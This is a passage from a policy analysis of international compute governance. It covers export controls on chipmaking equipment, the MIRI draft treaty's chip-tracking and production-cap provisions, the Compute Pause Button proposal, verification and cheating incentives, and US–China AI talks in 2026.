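The equipment is also easier to buy than a scanner. Huawei plans to stack logic dies using hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two dies directly. Epoch AI reports that export controls do not cover the main bonding and alignment machines, though they cover some of the tools for making vertical connections. Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, earned 27 percent of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Governments could control these machines too, but the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

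Denying packaging equipment might still slow Huawei. Epoch AI expects most of Huawei's planned fourfold gain in chip performance by 2028 to come from larger dies and more dies per package. Putting more dies in each package creates more chances for a costly failure, and stacking three or more layers would require some of the tools that export controls already cover.

Packaging lines are easy to build, which would threaten a cap as well, but the parties to a cap could require every member to declare its packaging plants and accept audits of its HBM. A buyer under export denial has made no such promise and would not let anyone check.

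### What scanner control does establish

The best argument for basing a cap on scanners is about future production. Governments worry about breakout, in which a party leaves an agreement and makes as many chips as possible before others can react. A new packaging line takes less than a year to build, while a fab takes two to three years and then needs scanners. Patel expects ASML to become the main limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029.

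ASML cannot expand quickly either. Patel describes a supply chain of more than 10,000 companies and thinks Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, probably has fewer than a thousand people working on them. Each scanner travels in pieces on many planes, and reassembling and testing it takes months. So the number of scanners a country has today limits its advanced chip production for some time. A country that had 50 scanners when it left an agreement could make at most about 14 gigawatts of Rubin-class chips a year, and it could not add scanners unless ASML supplied them.

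Restricting scanner sales could also limit the whole industry. If ASML had stopped deliveries when the world had 300 machines, the upper bound on capacity in 2030 would be 86 gigawatts a year instead of 200, before any gains in throughput. Other governments could check such a limit fairly easily from ASML's deliveries, without seeing what the fabs were printing. No other stage offers such an early and reliable limit on future capacity.

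The Dutch ban keeps China's EUV fleet at zero while TSMC, Samsung and others add hundreds of machines. A verified cap would also have to reassure China, so governments would have to limit sales to those companies. That means asking ASML to refuse its best customers and asking Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to accept fewer scanners. Even then, the number of scanners would limit chip output only to a level far above any cap that cut current production.

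A bound based on EUV would also last only as long as ASML remained the sole supplier of EUV machines. Patel expects China to have working ones by 2030, but not to make many. Epoch AI thinks China's efforts probably won't succeed until after 2030, and analysts cited by World Journal say that matching today's technology will take at least ten years. In the meantime, the bound would leave out the chips China makes with DUV scanners, including the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030.

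## How would draft AI agreements combine the three functions?

No single stage of the supply chain is good for counting, capping and denying chips, so draft international AI agreements spread these functions over several stages. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. MIRI wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until developers can build it safely.

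The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Article VI of the draft is meant to ensure that new accelerators go straight to those facilities, so it deals more with where each chip ends up than with the world total.

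### Article VI, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, a technical body, the CTB, would coordinate monitoring at plants that make HBM and logic chips, and at the test, packaging and assembly plants that follow. It would also track each chip through every sale until it is installed in a declared facility. Inspectors could then compare the records of one stage with those of the next. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the exact definition of an AI chip to a future annex.

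Paragraph 2 requires any plant that the CTB can't track to stop making AI chips until the CTB approves its monitoring. A verified cap fails when the parties can't show that uncounted output is low enough, and this rule would lower their estimate of it. China, for example, would have to admit inspectors to SMIC's 7-nanometer lines or stop making Huawei's dies there. The rule wouldn't stop production at secret plants or in countries that never join. Under paragraph 3, monitoring ends once the CTB has overseen a plant's closure or its switch to other products.

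Paragraphs 4 to 6 determine who may buy what:

| Product | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved, and tracked | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus | Presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only if the CTB authorizes and tracks it |

The last row means that a non-member might need permission even to buy phone processors.

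The only cap on output is in paragraph 7, under which the Executive Council "may" limit the number of AI chips members make each year. The limit would allow members to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to build up large stocks. The draft gives no figure or unit, so the parties would still have to choose among chips, TPP and the other measures. The drafters also considered banning all new AI chips, in case monitoring proved impossible, but preferred to keep the benefits of permitted uses.

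Article V would also help enforce a cap by counting broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until the CTB certifies their destruction. If inspectors applied this rule at test plants, a maker would gain nothing by recording good chips as failures. But an honest maker's failed chips would also use up part of its allowance until they were destroyed.

### Why equipment sales face stricter rules than chip sales

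Accelerators lose their value within a few years, but a country that buys the equipment to make them can keep replacing them. Suppose accelerators are useful for four years. A country that buys 1 million of them has no useful ones left in the fifth year, but a country that buys equipment to make 1 million a year has 4 million by the end of the fourth year and can stay at that level.

The drafters are especially worried that a country might join the agreement, build its own AI chip industry with equipment from other members, and then withdraw. For them, breakout means an attempt to create superintelligence, and not only to make more chips, before anyone else can stop it. The time this takes depends on how many chips a country has when it leaves:

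days needed = operations in the training run ÷ (chips × operations per chip per day)

MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days for 10²² operations, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 117 days for a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents and about 12 for one with a million, if all the chips could work together at the same efficiency. Limits on total production would therefore give other governments more time to respond.

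Because equipment sales need consensus, the United States and China could each veto them. Washington could keep EUV scanners out of China, as it does now with Dutch help, but Beijing would gain the power to stop ASML from supplying Intel's fabs in the United States. These vetoes would also make the definition of equipment contentious, because EUV scanners make both AI chips and other chips and could fall under either the strict rule or the one that leaves sales between members unrestricted.

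China may also object to being kept at its current level of chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents. If the Council based the cap on current production and the United States vetoed new equipment, China would be agreeing to stay far behind. Taiwan is another difficulty, since China claims the island and would have to accept its participation in some form before TSMC's plants could count as members' plants.

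### The Pause Button proposal

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors propose a "Compute Pause Button". They would count at several stages. A register would cover production and sales, and a separate system would track the inputs to chipmaking, including EUV scanners, design software, masks, special gases and the machines that bond stacked dies. Each finished chip would carry a cryptographic identifier so that officials could trace it between owners.

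Production caps would apply to chipmakers. Governments would agree on national production quotas and divide them among their own companies, which would need a license to produce above a set level. The paper's proposal is modeled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate use, and on OPEC, the oil exporters' group. OPEC is a discouraging precedent because its members have often exceeded their quotas.

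For denial, national export agencies would judge each sale by the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity, with a quota for each buyer. They could also enforce the production cap by denying scanners or design software to a maker that exceeded its quota. Control of lithography would therefore help enforce a cap, even though counting scanners can't verify one. The penalty would take effect slowly, because the maker's installed scanners would keep running.

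Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose controls that work after the sale. Under offline licensing, a chip could perform a fixed number of operations and would then need a new license, which officials could refuse if the chip had moved to a forbidden country. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a version in firmware, the chip's built-in software, to be possible within a year, but well-resourced governments might be able to tamper with it.

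| | MIRI draft | Pause Button |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | From HBM and logic fabrication to installation | Register of chip production and sales, plus tracking of equipment and finished chips |
| Capping | Optional yearly limit on members' total output | National quotas and production licenses |
| Denial | Mainly against non-members, plus a veto on equipment for members | National export licenses with quotas for each buyer |
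| Who decides | Executive Council, led by the United States and China | National agencies, coordinated by one or more international bodies |

The paper gives the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of governments that might hold production quotas. A cap limited to them would not cover China's output. The MIRI draft includes China from the start, which makes agreement harder to reach but makes the cap more likely to cover all production.

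### What do the other proposals include?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026. Only the MIRI draft and the Pause Button include production caps, and both also track production and control exports of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart's proposal includes tracking and export controls but no cap. Three others track production but include neither caps nor export controls.

Four of the eight proposals are about verification methods and don't set out a complete agreement, so the small number that include caps doesn't show that most experts reject caps. The proposals are also not fully independent, since Koopmanschap co-wrote the Pause Button paper and Aaron Scher co-wrote two of the others.

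Koopmanschap and Barten ask which controls would survive if dangerous AI needed less computing power. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the parties would have to keep lowering their limits on training. Chips that already exist would then become the main problem, because smaller data centers are harder to find. Satellites can usually spot a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment if nobody tries to hide it. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive equipment outside. At MIRI's estimated speed, its chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four months.

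They think control of new chips would hold up better. Inspectors would know about each accelerator from the start and follow it from the fab to a declared facility, so the control would not depend on how many chips a violation required. If this worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. Even if secret fabs became feasible, they would be easier to find than the data centers inspectors would be looking for by then.

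This argument depends on very accurate tracking. One hundred H100-equivalents is only 40 Blackwell GPUs, or 0.002 percent of the output of a plant that makes 2 million a year. An error that small would hardly matter to a cap, but inspectors could catch it only by accounting for every serial number. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that theft in transit becomes more useful as the limit falls, though they see no size at which tracking would stop working.

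Koopmanschap and Barten don't explain how rivals would check each other, which is their most important omission. The MIRI draft tries to address this with inspections and independent checks by both the United States and China. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say what should happen after someone finds a violation. They note that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single study and that deliberate hiding needs more research.

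### Production data can guide later denials

Both drafts would allow rivals to use production data against the country that supplied it. In the Pause Button proposal this is deliberate, since governments could consult the production register to refuse licenses to exporters with suspicious records. Before letting a country buy equipment, the MIRI draft's Executive Council would judge the risk that the country might withdraw, probably based partly on its own declarations. A government that expects denial later has a reason to withhold production data now, even if it intends to respect the cap.

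An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defense and strategy, argues that each gain in assurance about AI may expose more secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves more doubt. It compares this to a dispute in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection also gave the visitors a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

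The article is about an agreement to declare large training runs, but much of its argument applies to factories. An inventory of chips could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Production records would also reveal yields, customers and memory suppliers. Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but also infer secrets from the same records, including those they had stored years earlier.

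One proposed standard for monitoring is "filterability". It requires monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Suppose three plants make 400,000, 300,000 and 250,000 accelerators under a limit of 1 million. A sealed device could add the figures and report only that the total was within the limit. Rivals would learn little about any one plant, but inspectors could not detect a false total by visiting just one. The proposal describes it as conjecture whether such filtering could withstand a determined government.

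MIRI's drafters accept that inspections could leak sensitive information, but they think an unrestricted race to superintelligence would be worse. Military and intelligence data centers could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, although the drafters concede that uneven rules might make the agreement less viable. For training runs, the CTB would log who sees the data, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Article VI has no such rules for factory records, so its future annex would have to add them. The drafters argue that monitoring production would have little effect on other products, because inspectors can recognize accelerators by their large HBM capacity and specialized circuits.

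### A cap raises the reward for cheating

A cap makes accelerators scarcer, so a maker can earn more from each one it hides. The effect on resale depends on whether legal prices also rise. The table uses invented figures for an accelerator that costs $10,000 to make.

| | No cap | Cap, legal price rises | Cap, legal price stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal price | $30,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
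| Price a forbidden buyer pays | $45,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Middleman's gain from resale | $15,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Maker's gain from selling a hidden chip to a forbidden buyer | $35,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |

If a chip maker under a cap keeps its old price and rations chips among its customers, those customers can make much more than before by reselling them. If the legal price rises, resale may be no more profitable than before, but hiding production still is more profitable, and a hidden chip sold to a forbidden buyer evades both the cap and the denial. Governments that combine a cap with denial would therefore need to watch how makers price and allocate chips as well as how many they make.

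### Denial may attract members or create rivals

MIRI's drafters expect that access to AI chips would persuade countries to join. Members could buy chips and make them without a hostile response from other governments. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, but the drafters say members could stop these rentals too. The website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives the same reasoning alongside the treaty text.

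This incentive is strongest for countries that can't make their own accelerators, because without advanced fabs they would probably gain more by joining than by trying to copy TSMC, ASML and the memory makers. A country with its own chip industry could try to make its own accelerators instead. President Trump made this point about China in November, saying that if the United States stopped selling chips, "they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Huawei's recent history only partly supports his claim.

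The drafts largely avoid this problem by assuming that China joins from the start. If it did not, denial would increase the output that members could not count. Denial would be most useful after the main producers had joined, when it would apply mainly to countries with little capacity of their own.

### What have the United States and China discussed?

Official talks in 2026 had not reached any of these questions. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as the two countries' first AI dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced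 a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. His list, reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, includes neither chip counts nor production limits.

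After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU reported no details of their content, timing or application.

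Chips were a prominent issue between the United States and China, but the dispute was over denial. The United States had tightened its export controls days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing's priority is to stop further controls. Chinese negotiators with that aim would have little reason to let inspectors see SMIC's or Huawei's production.

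The planned incident channel is closer to a bargain in which rivals warn each other while both continue to develop AI, which War on the Rocks considers more attainable than a cap. A hotline does not require either country to reveal how many accelerators it makes. The leaders' next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in December.
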